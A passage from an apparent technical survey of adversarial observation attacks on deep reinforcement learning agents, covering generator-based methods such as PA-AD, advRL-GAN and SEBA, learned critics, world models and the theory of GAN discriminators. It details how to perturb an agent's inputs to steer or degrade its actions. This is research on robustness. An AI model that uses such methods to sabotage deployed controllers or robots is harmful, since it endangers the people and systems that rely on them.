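Only the generator's parameters $\theta$ change. In this loss the altered frame belongs inside $Q$, because the generator and the victim together form the new critic. When the loss is small, the victim's outputs on altered frames estimate the return under the attacker's reward if the attack continues. The victim picks the action with the largest output, so it then acts in the attacker's interest. This is harder than just changing how the victim ranks the actions, because the perturbation must also make the outputs roughly match the values under the attacker's reward.

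In the experiments, the victims played Pong, and the attacker received one point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. Eight victims trained to win hit this target about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as networks trained from scratch to do so. The generator's last layer limited the perturbation's $L_2$ length to about 2.8, or about four brightness levels per pixel if spread evenly over the input. The changes were visible. Training became unstable with larger limits.

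Tretschk and colleagues also tried a per-step alternative, in which a separate DQN trained for the new reward chose an action and FGSM altered the frame to make the victim take it. This did about as well as the generator on the five victims they had trained themselves. On three longer-trained victims released by OpenAI, FGSM produced the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time, and the generator was clearly better. Training the generator requires access to the victim's gradients and the game, and the attacker has to retrain it if the victim changes.

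The N-attack in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea with $r^A = -r$, so the generator minimises the victim's return. It keeps each change within the budget by multiplying a tanh output, which lies between −1 and 1, by $\epsilon$. On the driving simulator TORCS, it lowered the return further than FGSM did and caused many more crashes, but the paper shows this only in graphs. The conference version (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) omits the N-attack. It reports that FGSM alone cut the reward over the first 500 frames from 571 to 5.8, so a stronger attack had little forward progress left to prevent.

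### Separating the plan from the perturbation

Choosing a harmful action is a small problem even when the observation is large. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while a perturbation has thousands of numbers. PA-AD, the attack that Sun and colleagues propose, therefore splits the work between two parts, a director and an actor. For a victim that always takes its preferred action, the director chooses a target action $\hat a$, and the actor uses the victim's gradients to find the observation that favours this action most:

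$$s' = \arg\max_{s' \in B(s)} \left[\pi(\hat a \mid s') - \max_{a \neq \hat a} \pi(a \mid s')\right]$$

The director learns by reinforcement learning, with the victim's reward negated. It learns from the outcome of the actor's best attempt, so it discovers which actions the actor can force within the budget. For a victim with a stochastic policy, the director chooses which way to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as it can. Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director and actor together form the strongest possible attack.

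In Atari games, PA-AD succeeded where learning from reward alone had failed. With a budget of 0.0002, it made the DQN victim lose Pong by 21 points, the worst possible score. Changing the victim's preferred action with the same budget made it lose by 10. In RoadRunner, PA-AD reduced the victim's score from about 46,000 to zero, while the adversary trained on reward alone left it at about 44,000.

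The MuJoCo results are closer. The table gives the victim's average return in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, where the victims were PPO policies:

| Robot | No attack | MAD (changes the action) | Robust Sarsa (critic) | OPTIMAL (reward alone) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
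| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The ordering matches the argument about planning, since the two attacks that minimise the return beat the two short-sighted ones on every robot. OPTIMAL and PA-AD are both optimal in theory, but each clearly beats the other on at least one robot. In practice, both are limited by how well the attacker learns, so we can't tell from the proofs which method is stronger. PA-AD also solves an optimisation problem at every step, so it is still a per-step gradient attack. A generator that received the target action as an extra input could in principle replace the actor and avoid that computation.

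Qiaoben and colleagues separate the two tasks more completely. They first train a deceptive policy $\pi^-$, which plays the game itself with true observations and tries to get the lowest return. They then alter each of the victim's observations so that the victim imitates this policy:

$$s' = \arg\min_{s' \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi^-(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

They solve this with FGSM or PGD, but the same divergence could serve as a generator's loss. In Atari games, the deceptive policy took one million steps to train, compared with 10 to 40 million for the victims.

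With ten steps of PGD, the attack reduced a DQN victim's score in Space Invaders from 509 to 0, while the best other attack reduced it to 80. In BeamRider it reduced the score from 2,252 to 7, compared with 134 for the best other attack. In Pong, every gradient attack on an A2C victim brought the score to −21 or very close to it, including those that only change the preferred action. A wrong move in Pong often loses the point soon, so planning probably adds little there unless the budget is tiny. Each Atari score is an average over only five games.

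Qiaoben and colleagues' attack also beat OPTIMAL on three of the four MuJoCo robots, but OPTIMAL was stronger on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, their attack reduced the return to −30, compared with 880 under OPTIMAL. The other attacks may not have been at full strength in this comparison. Robust Sarsa reduced Hopper's return only to 2,808, although Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to 794 with the same attack and a nearly identical budget.

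The deceptive policy is trained without any budget, so it may rely on actions that the attacker can't force. Qiaoben and colleagues call their assumption "optimistic", and their proof that the attack beats others requires the victim to imitate the deceptive policy closely. Suppose the budget in the example is too small to deceive the victim on the ledge. The deceptive policy still takes R, so the attacker lets the victim go to the ledge, and the victim collects 7 instead of the 6 it would have collected under the short-sighted attacker.

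### A critic that accounts for the attack

A critic trained on the victim's behaviour under attack avoids both the pessimistic and the optimistic assumption. In the example, the attacker starts with the ordinary critic, which gives 6 for L and 7 for R, so it forces L at the start. By the same critic's estimates, deceiving the victim on the ledge is also worthwhile. When the attacker retrains the critic with this attack running, the estimate for R drops to −8, and the attacker lets the victim take R. If the budget is too small to deceive the victim on the ledge, the estimate for R stays at 7 and the attacker keeps forcing L.

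The new critic can learn this only if the victim sometimes reaches the ledge, which the first version of the attack prevents. The attacker therefore has to let the victim take R occasionally during training. The critic also has to be updated as the generator improves, because each improvement changes the returns the critic should predict. SEBA, which works without the victim's gradients, alternates between training a critic of this kind and training its generator.

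## How can a generator be trained without access to the victim's gradients?

An attacker can train the generator using the actions the victim takes on altered frames and the rewards that follow. Two published systems, advRL-GAN and SEBA, do this with a generator, a discriminator and a fixed victim policy. The advRL-GAN system makes alterations more likely if low returns follow them. SEBA trains a critic on altered frames and uses the critic's gradient in place of the victim's. Both systems need a long training run against the victim, but neither has to query it after training.

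### The part of the gradient that only the victim has

With full access and continuous actions, the gradient for the generator's weights $W_G$ is a product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial Q(s, \pi(s'))}{\partial W_G} = \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial \pi(s')}{\partial s'} \cdot \frac{\partial G(s)}{\partial W_G}$$

The attacker can get the first factor from its own critic and the last from its own generator. The middle factor describes how the victim's action responds to each pixel, and computing it requires the victim's parameters. The attacker could instead estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time and recording the action, but this takes at least one query for each of the 21,168 values in a colour frame. At that rate, SEBA's training budget of 800,000 queries would cover about 38 frames.

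In *PGN*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used the victim's gradients to train a generator, without a discriminator, against DQN policies in four Atari games. The main term of the loss compares the victim's Q-values on the altered frame with a target that ranks the action with the lowest Q-value on the clean frame first. The target is built with Baluja and Fischer's re-ranking method, and two further terms penalise large perturbations. Because the error backpropagates through the victim to the generator, the loss is easy to minimise by gradient descent. A version that only pushed the victim away from its preferred action had little effect outside Pong, which supports aiming for the worst action. advRL-GAN also aims for the worst action, but without the victim's gradients.

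### advRL-GAN: altering a compressed description of the frame

*Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) introduces advRL-GAN as an alternative to transfer attacks, which can fail when the substitute policy differs from the victim. The attack works on the frame's latent features, a compressed description that an encoder network computes. Yu and Sun chose these features because they are sensitive to perturbations, the same reason AdvGAN++ uses them.

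An encoder $F_\phi$ turns the clean frame into latent features, the attack adds a shift $\delta$, and the generator $G_\theta$ draws a new frame from the result:

$$\tilde z_t = F_\phi(s_t) + \delta, \qquad s'_t = G_\theta(\tilde z_t)$$

Yu and Sun call the encoder and the shift $\delta$ together the attack agent. They list $\delta$ among the trained parameters, so it appears to be the same for every frame. Adding a constant to the encoder's output has the same effect as changing the bias of its last layer, so any differences in the alteration from frame to frame must come from the weights of the encoder and the generator.

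AdvGAN's generator outputs only a perturbation, but this generator outputs the whole frame. Any error it makes in the background becomes part of the victim's input. The attack has no perturbation budget, so only a penalty in the loss keeps the new frame close to the original.

The discriminator $D_\omega$ comes from the Wasserstein GAN, a variant in which the discriminator gives each frame a score of any size instead of a probability. It minimises

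$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\left[D_\omega(s'_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_\omega(s_t)\right]$$

which pushes the scores of clean frames up and those of altered frames down. If the score can't change faster than the frame itself, the largest possible gap between the two averages equals the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the altered frames to give them the same distribution as the clean ones. An ordinary discriminator that separates the two groups perfectly may give the generator almost no gradient, and the Wasserstein version was designed to avoid this.

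The generator and the attack agent minimise

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[D_\omega(s'_t)\right] + 10\,L_{\text{adv}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{latent}} + 10\,L_{\text{norm}}$$

The first term rewards a high score from the discriminator. $L_{\text{norm}}$ is the $\ell_1$ distance between the altered and clean frames. $L_{\text{latent}}$ is the KL divergence between the distribution of the shifted latent features and a standard normal distribution. This term keeps the features in a region where the generator has learned to produce plausible frames. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is meant to make the victim take its worst action.

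### The worst-action loss

Yu and Sun argue that lowering the probability of the best action isn't enough, because the victim may then choose an action that is nearly as good. They therefore look up the action that the victim considers least likely on the clean frame, $a^w_t = \arg\min_a \pi(a \mid s_t)$, and aim for that one. With $\pi_A$ for the attack agent, the loss as printed is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p(a^i_t \mid s'_t)\, \log \pi_A(s_t)\right]$$

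where $p$ is 1 for the worst action and 0 for every other action.

The logarithm in this loss contains the wrong quantity, though the formula otherwise resembles the cross-entropy loss used for classifiers. The attack agent outputs latent features, not probabilities of game actions, and $\log \pi_A(s_t)$ is the same for every action $i$. Since $p$ is 1 for exactly one action, the sum equals $\log \pi_A(s_t)$ whichever action is worst, so the loss as written doesn't depend on the victim.

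There are two plausible corrections. One replaces $\pi_A(s_t)$ with $\pi(a^w_t \mid s'_t)$, the probability that the victim takes its worst action on the altered frame. This matches Yu and Sun's description of the loss, but minimising it by gradient descent, as their algorithm does, requires the victim's gradients. The other sets $p$ to 1 only if the victim takes the worst action on the altered frame. The loss would then make successful latent features more likely without needing the victim's gradients, but it doesn't match the printed definition of $p$. The equations don't show which version the experiments used, so the claim that advRL-GAN is a black-box attack depends on Yu and Sun's statement that it needs no internal parameters.

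The attacker doesn't need gradients, but finding $a^w_t$ requires the probability of every action, not just the action the victim chose. SEBA doesn't need these probabilities. The least likely action may also not be the most harmful. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik et al., 2017) instead defines the worst action as the one with the lowest Q-value, which is an estimate of return. Yu and Sun's victims were policies trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which learns action probabilities and state values but no Q-values. Such a policy may give several bad actions probabilities near zero, and their order is then little evidence of how much each would reduce the return.

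### Learning from negated rewards

The attack agent learns from the victim's negated rewards with REINFORCE, the basic form of the update behind Zhang and colleagues' learned adversary. The update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\phi,\delta} J = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_{\phi,\delta} \log \pi_A(s_t)\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

This update changes only the encoder and the shift, while the generator learns only from $L_G$. The trial-and-error search is therefore over latent features instead of thousands of pixel values, where the learned adversary had struggled.

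The update is still noisy because it weights every step by the return of the whole episode, including points that the victim lost before that step. Counting only later rewards would give the same gradient on average with less noise. REINFORCE also requires the attack agent to choose its latent features at random, but the encoder and shift, as described, produce one fixed output for each frame. Sampling from a normal distribution centered on that output would solve this and would also provide a distribution for computing $L_{\text{latent}}$.

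The training loop has three stages. Each game step begins with the generation stage, in which the attacker looks up the victim's worst action, produces the altered frame and updates the encoder, shift and generator with $L_G$. In the discrimination stage, the attacker updates the discriminator. The victim then acts on the altered frame, and the attacker stores the negated reward. In the attack stage, after the episode ends, the attacker uses the stored rewards to make the REINFORCE update. Training ran for 800,000 steps in each of six Atari games.

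The worst-action loss and the rewards can favour different attacks. In the earlier example with the ledge, the victim prefers R, so its least likely action is L. The worst-action loss therefore favours steering the victim to L, where it still collects 6, while the rewards favour letting it walk to the ledge and deceiving it there.

Yu and Sun retrained the attack with one term removed at a time. In Pong, the complete attack lowered the victim's average score from 20.62 to −12.07. Without the worst-action loss, the score went back to about 20.5, so REINFORCE and the remaining terms did not produce a harmful attack on their own. Removing the latent prior or the $\ell_1$ penalty had almost the same effect, although neither contains information about the victim.

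Removing the penalty on the size of the changes made the attack weaker and the changes larger in all six games, even though such a penalty should limit an attack. The most likely explanation is that training is unstable and often fails when the setup changes. The differences are reported without the spread between training runs, so they are weak evidence for the value of any single loss term.

A later test suggests that the general method doesn't depend on the victim being trained with A3C. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used advRL-GAN as a baseline on Breakout against victims trained with four different algorithms. The attack cut their returns from 356–427 to 9–38. Generating the attack with a substitute policy resulted in returns of 41–48. However, the paper describes the attack as training with TRPO, a more stable algorithm than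 REINFORCE, so this isn't an exact replication.

### SEBA: a critic in place of the victim

In SEBA, which Huang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, the attacker receives only actions from the victim, not probabilities or gradients. The main victims were policies that control simulated bodies from images, in five tasks such as walking on two legs.

The attacker first needs to know how much return the victim will collect while the attack continues. SEBA estimates this with a shadow critic, which trains on the loss

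$$L_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_t + \gamma\,\bar Q(s'_{t+1}) - Q(s'_t, a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

This is the usual Bellman error, except that both frames are altered. $\bar Q(s'_{t+1})$ is the critic's average estimate over the actions the victim may take on the next altered frame, so the estimates include the damage from later alterations. Robust Sarsa's critic leaves this damage out because it learns from play without an attack.

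The discriminator trains on the ordinary GAN loss for telling clean frames from altered ones. The generator's loss over a batch of $B$ frames is

$$L_G = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\left[-\log D(s'_k) + \lambda\, Q(s'_k, a_k)\right]$$

The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the altered frame as clean, and the second is small when the critic predicts a low return. A later equation puts a minus sign on the gradient of the critic's term. This is almost certainly a misprint, because gradient descent with that sign would raise the victim's expected return, while the loss, the stated aim and the results are all consistent with lowering it.

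Huang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for all tasks, so the balance between harm and realism depends on the scale of the game's rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the critic's term ten times larger and leave the discriminator's term unchanged.

The generator and the critic depend on each other, and training both at once is often unstable, so SEBA alternates between two stages. For 5,000 steps, it freezes the generator and discriminator while the victim plays on altered frames and the critic learns from the results. For the next 5,000 steps, it freezes the critic and updates the generator and discriminator, using the frames the generator alters and the actions the victim takes in response. SEBA repeats this cycle 20 times.

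### Why the critic's slope is useful at all

The victim's action $a_k$ enters the generator's loss as a constant, so the generator learns only from how $Q(s', a)$ changes with the altered frame while the action stays the same. This is a gap in the method, because in the game the altered frame affects the return only by changing the action. If a perfect critic took the true state, the altered frame and the action as separate inputs, its estimate of the return would depend only on the true state and the action, so its slope with respect to the altered frame would be zero.

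Huang and colleagues don't address this. We can infer from their equations two ways SEBA's critic could still supply a useful gradient, though they didn't test either one.

The first depends on the fact that the altered frame and the action always occur together in the critic's training data. Suppose the true state stays the same and the attacker adds a pattern of strength $x$, between 0 and 1. The victim responds with the action $a = x$, and its return is $10 - 8a$. For any number $w$, the critic

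$$Q(x, a) = 10 - 8\left(wx + (1-w)a\right)$$

fits these data perfectly, because $x$ and $a$ are always equal. Its slope with respect to the pattern, with the action held constant, is $-8w$. If $w = 1$, the critic attributes the whole effect to the pattern and the generator receives the full slope. If $w = 0$, it attributes everything to the action and the generator receives nothing. A linear critic trained by gradient descent from zero weights ends at $w = 1/2$, which gives the right direction at half the size. A deep network may divide the effect differently, and nothing in the loss controls how.

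If this account is right, SEBA should work less well against victims that act more randomly, unless the slope comes from somewhere else. When the victim's actions vary randomly on the same frame, the data show the effect of the action separately, and training should push $w$ towards zero. The critic must also be trained on different alterations of similar frames. The generator produces only one alteration per frame at any time, so most of this variety has to come from earlier rounds, whose results remain in the stored data.

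The altered frame is also the critic's only information about the true state. A frame in which the walker seems to be falling has a low value, so the slope points towards frames that look like bad situations. A victim that reacts to a fall that isn't happening may take the wrong action and make the walker fall. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this effect deliberately. Their white-box attack lowers the victim's own estimate of its future return, which they say "indirectly induces suboptimal actions".

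The effect isn't reliable. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the observation's value in this way on Walker2d, the victim kept almost all of its return. CIVA reduced the return on a walking task by 26% with a budget three times as large as SEBA's, although CIVA's victim has a memory that makes single frames less important.

### Training the critic on clean frames

One of SEBA's ablations bears on this question. Huang and colleagues trained the critic on clean frames and left everything else the same. They also ran SEBA without its world model, a learned simulator of the game. The table gives the victim's average return:

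| Task | No attack | SEBA | Critic trained on clean frames | No world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.26 | 1.61 | 19.25 | 0.18 |
| Walker Walk | 944.28 | 35.74 | 118.11 | 36.01 |
| Walker Run | 718.15 | 17.09 | 60.27 | 28.04 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.90 | 0.30 | 12.98 | 0.00 |
| Hopper Stand | 849.60 | 1.25 | 10.78 | 0.35 |

Training the critic on clean frames made the attack weaker on every task. It raised the victim's return more than removing the discriminator did, so the choice of frames matters. But the attack still removed at least 87% of the return on every task. A critic that has never seen an altered frame can't have learned from the data how particular alterations affect the return, so most of the damage doesn't depend on that knowledge. The slope towards bad-looking frames may be enough to cause it.

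The ablation doesn't show why altered frames help. A critic trained on them may predict later attacks better, or it may have learned which alterations do harm. It may also just be more accurate on the frames the generator produces. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022), Liu, Guo and colleagues keep the unaltered state in the critic and let the gradient flow through the action because, they say, the critic is inaccurate on unfamiliar states. Training on altered frames solves the accuracy problem, but it doesn't restore the missing gradient path through the victim.

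A useful control would be to train the same generator against a critic trained on shuffled returns. If the victim still did badly, the critic's estimates would matter less than the generator's large, consistent changes to every frame.

### A critic for the alteration itself

The attacker could avoid the problem by leaving the action out of the critic. In the attacker's own decision process, the altered observation is the action, so the natural critic takes the true state and the altered observation:

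$$Q_A(s, s') = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the victim's expected return if the attack continues. The slope of $Q_A$ with respect to $s'$ includes the victim's response, which is the missing factor. The attacker can learn $Q_A$ from recorded play by fitting it to the rewards that follow each alteration, and it only needs to observe the victim's rewards. The data must include several different alterations of similar frames, which the attacker can ensure by adding random noise to the generator's output.

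*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) applies this idea to image classifiers. Its critic takes only a perturbation $\delta$ and learns to predict the attacker's reward $r$ by minimising $(Q(\delta) - r)^2$. A second network then searches for perturbations that the critic rates highly. This is simpler than attacking a policy because each attempt ends after one step. The method trains a new critic for every image, so it doesn't produce a generator that works on new images in one pass.

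He and colleagues' own attack is a transformer that generates each perturbation in one pass. It uses a critic $Q(s, a, \delta)$ that takes the perturbation as a separate input. They compare the critic's output with a second estimate, $V(s, a)$, to decide which perturbations did more harm than usual. If $a$ is the action the victim took, the same objection applies, because the perturbation affects the current step only through that action. The perturbation can still affect later steps, because the generator takes its own past perturbations as input.

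### Replacing the game with a learned simulator

SEBA's world model reduces the number of steps the attacker must take in the real environment. Its design follows IRIS, an earlier system that learns to play games inside a learned simulator. An encoder turns each frame into a short list of discrete tokens. A transformer predicts the next frame's tokens and the reward from the earlier tokens and actions, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into an image. Training minimises the error in the predicted tokens plus the squared error in the predicted reward.

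Huang and colleagues first collect real play and train the world model on it for 200,000 updates. SEBA then simulates four further steps from each real frame. At each step, the generator alters the simulated frame, the real victim chooses an action, and the world model predicts what happens next. The text describes training on a mixture of real and simulated steps, but the printed algorithm stores only the simulated ones when the world model is on.

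SEBA used 160,000 environment queries with the world model and 800,000 without it, a fivefold difference that one would expect if every real step comes with four imagined ones. The attack was about equally strong either way, except on Walker Run, where it was somewhat stronger with the world model. The short rollouts probably help, because prediction errors can accumulate over only four steps.

The world model doesn't reduce the number of queries to the victim, which stayed at 800,000 because the victim has to act on imagined frames too. The model therefore helps an attacker who can't easily run the environment many times, as with a physical robot, but not one with limited access to the victim. The attacker must also be able to show the victim frames that never occurred in the environment. The query counts leave out computation, so they don't show whether SEBA uses fewer resources overall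 once training the world model is included.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses recordings of a robot behaving safely to learn a surrogate policy, what counts as unsafe, and how actions change the next observation. The attack uses the surrogate's gradients in place of the victim's, so neither the learning nor the search for perturbations requires queries to the victim. However, the perturbations must then transfer from the surrogate to the victim, a problem that advRL-GAN was meant to avoid.

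### Steering the victim towards a chosen action

Huang and colleagues also tested whether SEBA can control what the victim does. Each action in their tasks is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, such as the forces at the joints. They chose one number in the list and a target range 0.2 wide, and counted a success whenever the victim's value for that number fell within the range. On Walker Walk, for example, the target for the fifth of six numbers was −0.6 to −0.4.

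SEBA succeeded 91.3% of the time on that task, compared with 37.2% for PGD and 53.2% for a per-step attack that uses a critic. Across the five tasks, its success rate was between 91.3% and 98.8%. Evenly spread actions would fall in a range of this width 10% of the time. Real policies don't spread their actions evenly, though, and the results don't include how often the victims chose such actions without an attack. On Hopper Stand, where even PGD reached 76.6%, part of the success may come from a target the victim already favoured.

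The method behind these results is also unclear. The published objective is

$$\max_\phi\ Q(s_t + G_\phi(s_t),\, a_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_t^{(i)} \in \mathcal{R}_{\text{target}}$$

where $a_t^{(i)}$ is the chosen number and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{target}}$ is the target range. This maximises the critic's estimate, while the ordinary attack minimises it. With the same shadow critic, it would favour a high return for the victim as long as the chosen number stayed in range. That could be intentional, if the aim is to control one joint without disturbing the rest, or the critic may have learned from a different reward. The condition on the action is also hard to enforce, because the attacker has no gradient from the victim's action to the generator. A critic trained with a reward for hitting the range would solve both problems, but the paper describes a change only to the generator's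 objective.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also tries to induce chosen actions, here in vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Its black-box version needs access only to the victim's predicted actions. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, keeps the attack natural-looking without a discriminator. The result is a single visible patch that has to work across many scenes, so it is closer to the fixed patterns of earlier attacks than to a generator that alters each observation separately.

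## What does the discriminator constrain, and what does it miss?

The discriminator constrains the altered frames only as a group. It pushes the generator to produce the same kinds of image as the clean frames, in the same proportions, but it doesn't make each altered frame resemble the frame it replaced. That requires a perturbation budget or another limit on the size of the change. In the two reinforcement learning systems, the discriminator made the alterations smaller or the altered frames more like clean ones. Published results differ on whether it also makes the attack stronger.

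### What an ideal discriminator measures

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of frame $x$ among the clean frames and $q(x)$ its probability among the altered ones. With the usual logarithmic loss, frame $x$ contributes $p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to the quantity that the discriminator maximises. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best possible output, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed:

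$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

If a frame is three times as common among clean frames as among altered ones, the optimal discriminator $D^*$ outputs 0.75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes $D^*$ as the Bayes classifier for a two-sample test, which is the classifier that best guesses which of two populations an example came from.

Putting $D^*$ back into the GAN objective leaves a quantity that depends only on the two populations:

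$$-\log 4 + 2\,\text{JSD}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \text{JSD}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Here $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the populations are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$ or about 0.69, when they have no frames in common. Training a generator against an ideal discriminator therefore pushes $q$ toward $p$. The formula does not depend on which clean frame each altered frame came from.

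In both SEBA and advRL-GAN, the discriminator's clean frames come from the same attacked episodes as the altered frames. If the attack makes a walker fall over, unaltered images of the fallen walker count as clean. The discriminator can therefore penalise an unnatural image of the fall, but it can't penalise the attack for causing the fall.

### Two frames that change places

Suppose a simplified game of Pong has only two frames, which are equally common. The ball is heading for the top corner in frame A and the bottom corner in frame B. The generator shows the victim frame B whenever the true frame is A, and frame A whenever the true frame is B.

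Half of the clean frames are A and half are B, and the same is true of the altered frames. So $D^*$ is 0.5 for both frames, the JSD is zero, and the generator gets the best possible realism score. Yet every observation is false, and a victim that follows the ball moves its paddle the wrong way every time.

The exact swap works only because the two frames are equally common. If A made up 90% of the clean frames, it would make up 10% of the altered ones. The best discriminator would give A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.1, and the JSD would be about 0.37, more than half of its maximum. But a real game has many frames of similar frequency, so many swaps are available to a generator.

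*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which converts images from one style to another, makes the same point. A large enough network can map its inputs to any random permutation of the target images without changing the overall distribution. Ten equally common frames have 3,628,800 permutations, and the discriminator gives them all the same score, although only one leaves every frame unchanged. In an attack, the rest of the loss then pushes the generator towards permutations that harm the victim.

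The 2017 paper adds a second network that has to recover the original image from the output. This would not prevent the swap, because swapping the frames again restores the originals exactly. AdvGAN partly avoids the problem by comparing an altered 3 only with real 3s, so a 3 altered into a realistic 7 can't pass. This doesn't work for Pong, because its frames have no such classes.

Another option is to show the discriminator each clean frame next to its altered version. It would then detect the swap, but also every other alteration. Because any difference between the two images would reveal an alteration, the discriminator would be little more than a complicated measure of the distance between them.

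### What the size limits do

The perturbation budget directly rules out the swap, because moving a bright ball across a dark background changes some pixels by far more than the 8/255 that SEBA allows. AdvGAN's limit of 0.3 on MNIST leaves much more room for visible changes.

The $\ell_1$ penalty that advRL-GAN uses instead of a budget limits the average change better than it limits the change to any single pixel. In Pong, the average change was 0.000155 per pixel, which over a stack of four 84 by 84 frames adds up to about four pixels changed from black to white. That might be enough to alter a small ball in one frame, so a low average doesn't guarantee that the important objects are unchanged.

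Yu and Sun show that their alterations are concentrated around the right paddle in Pong and around the paddle and ball in Breakout, which they take as evidence that the attack produces more natural frames. But the concentration may instead come from the $\ell_1$ penalty, which is no larger for a concentrated change than for the same total change spread over the screen. Altering the area around the ball or paddle is also an efficient way to mislead a Pong player.

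Limiting how much each frame can change also limits the difference between the distributions of clean and altered frames. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that adding random noise to a distribution moves it by a Wasserstein distance no greater than the typical size of the noise. The same reasoning applies to a perturbation budget. If each of a frame's 21,168 values changes by at most 8/255, the whole change has an $L_2$ length of at most 4.6, so the Wasserstein distance between clean and altered frames is also at most 4.6. The largest possible $L_2$ distance between two frames is about 145.

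Matching the populations doesn't limit how much individual frames change, even though a tight budget does guarantee that the populations are close. In the swap, the populations are at distance zero although every frame has changed a great deal.

The generator can still produce speckled noise, stripes or smooth shading within the budget. These may have the same maximum change but look very different. The discriminator's main use in an attack like SEBA is that it can influence which of them the generator produces.

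### Why faint noise can be easy to detect

A discriminator may easily detect a perturbation that a person can't see. The background in Pong is a single colour, so a clean frame never contains a background pixel that is slightly too bright. Similarly, if clean pixel values are always multiples of 1/255, a value between two multiples must come from the attack. A perfect discriminator could use either clue, though a real network may not learn to.

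When no altered frame is also a possible clean frame, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is $\log 2$ however small the change is. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel lines a distance $\theta$ apart. The Wasserstein distance between them is $\theta$, so it shrinks smoothly as they approach, while the JSD stays at $\log 2$ until they coincide and then drops to zero.

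This measure penalizes one slightly wrong pixel as heavily as a screen full of static, so a perfect discriminator would not push the generator toward fainter alterations. The generator could improve its score only by leaving some frames unchanged or replacing them with other frames that really occur in the game.

This also affects the gradient. A perfect discriminator outputs zero for every altered frame and for all frames very close to it, so small changes to the frame don't change the output. Arjovsky and Bottou show what happens when a discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of this perfect one, in both its output and its slope. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.) The gradient that the original GAN loss passes to the generator's weights then has a length below

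$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ limits how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. As the discriminator approaches perfection, the gradient disappears.

Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on an ordinary image GAN. They stopped training the generator after 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the generated images looked good. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

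The proof that a GAN's generated data will match the real data assumes an ideal discriminator, but in practice the generator often learns only because the discriminator is imperfect. In an attack, the discriminator is a network of limited size that penalises only the differences it has learned to detect so far. Frames that fool it may not fool a different discriminator, or the same one after more training.

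### Three choices of loss

The original GAN generator minimises $\log(1 - D)$, which can fail because this loss has little slope when the generator most needs to change. If the discriminator's output is $D = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$, where $f$ is a score that can take any value, the slope of the loss with respect to $f$ is $-D$. When the discriminator assigns a 99% probability that a frame is altered, $D$ is 0.01 and the slope is only 1% of its maximum size.

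SEBA uses the standard fix of minimising $-\log D$ instead. The slope is then $-(1-D)$, or −0.99 in the same case. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in the original GAN paper because it gives stronger gradients early in training. Huang and colleagues don't explain why they chose it, but it is a common default. SEBA's strict pixel limit also makes the realism term less important for controlling the size of the change.

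A larger slope doesn't guarantee a useful direction. Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the errors of a nearly perfect discriminator as random noise and found that the generator's updates then had infinite variance. They acknowledge that their model makes too strong an assumption, that the errors in $D$ and in its slope are independent, but in their experiments the gradients did grow quickly and become noisier.

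They also worked out what the $-\log D$ update minimises when the discriminator is ideal and the two populations overlap:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - 2\,\text{JSD}(q \,\|\, p)$$

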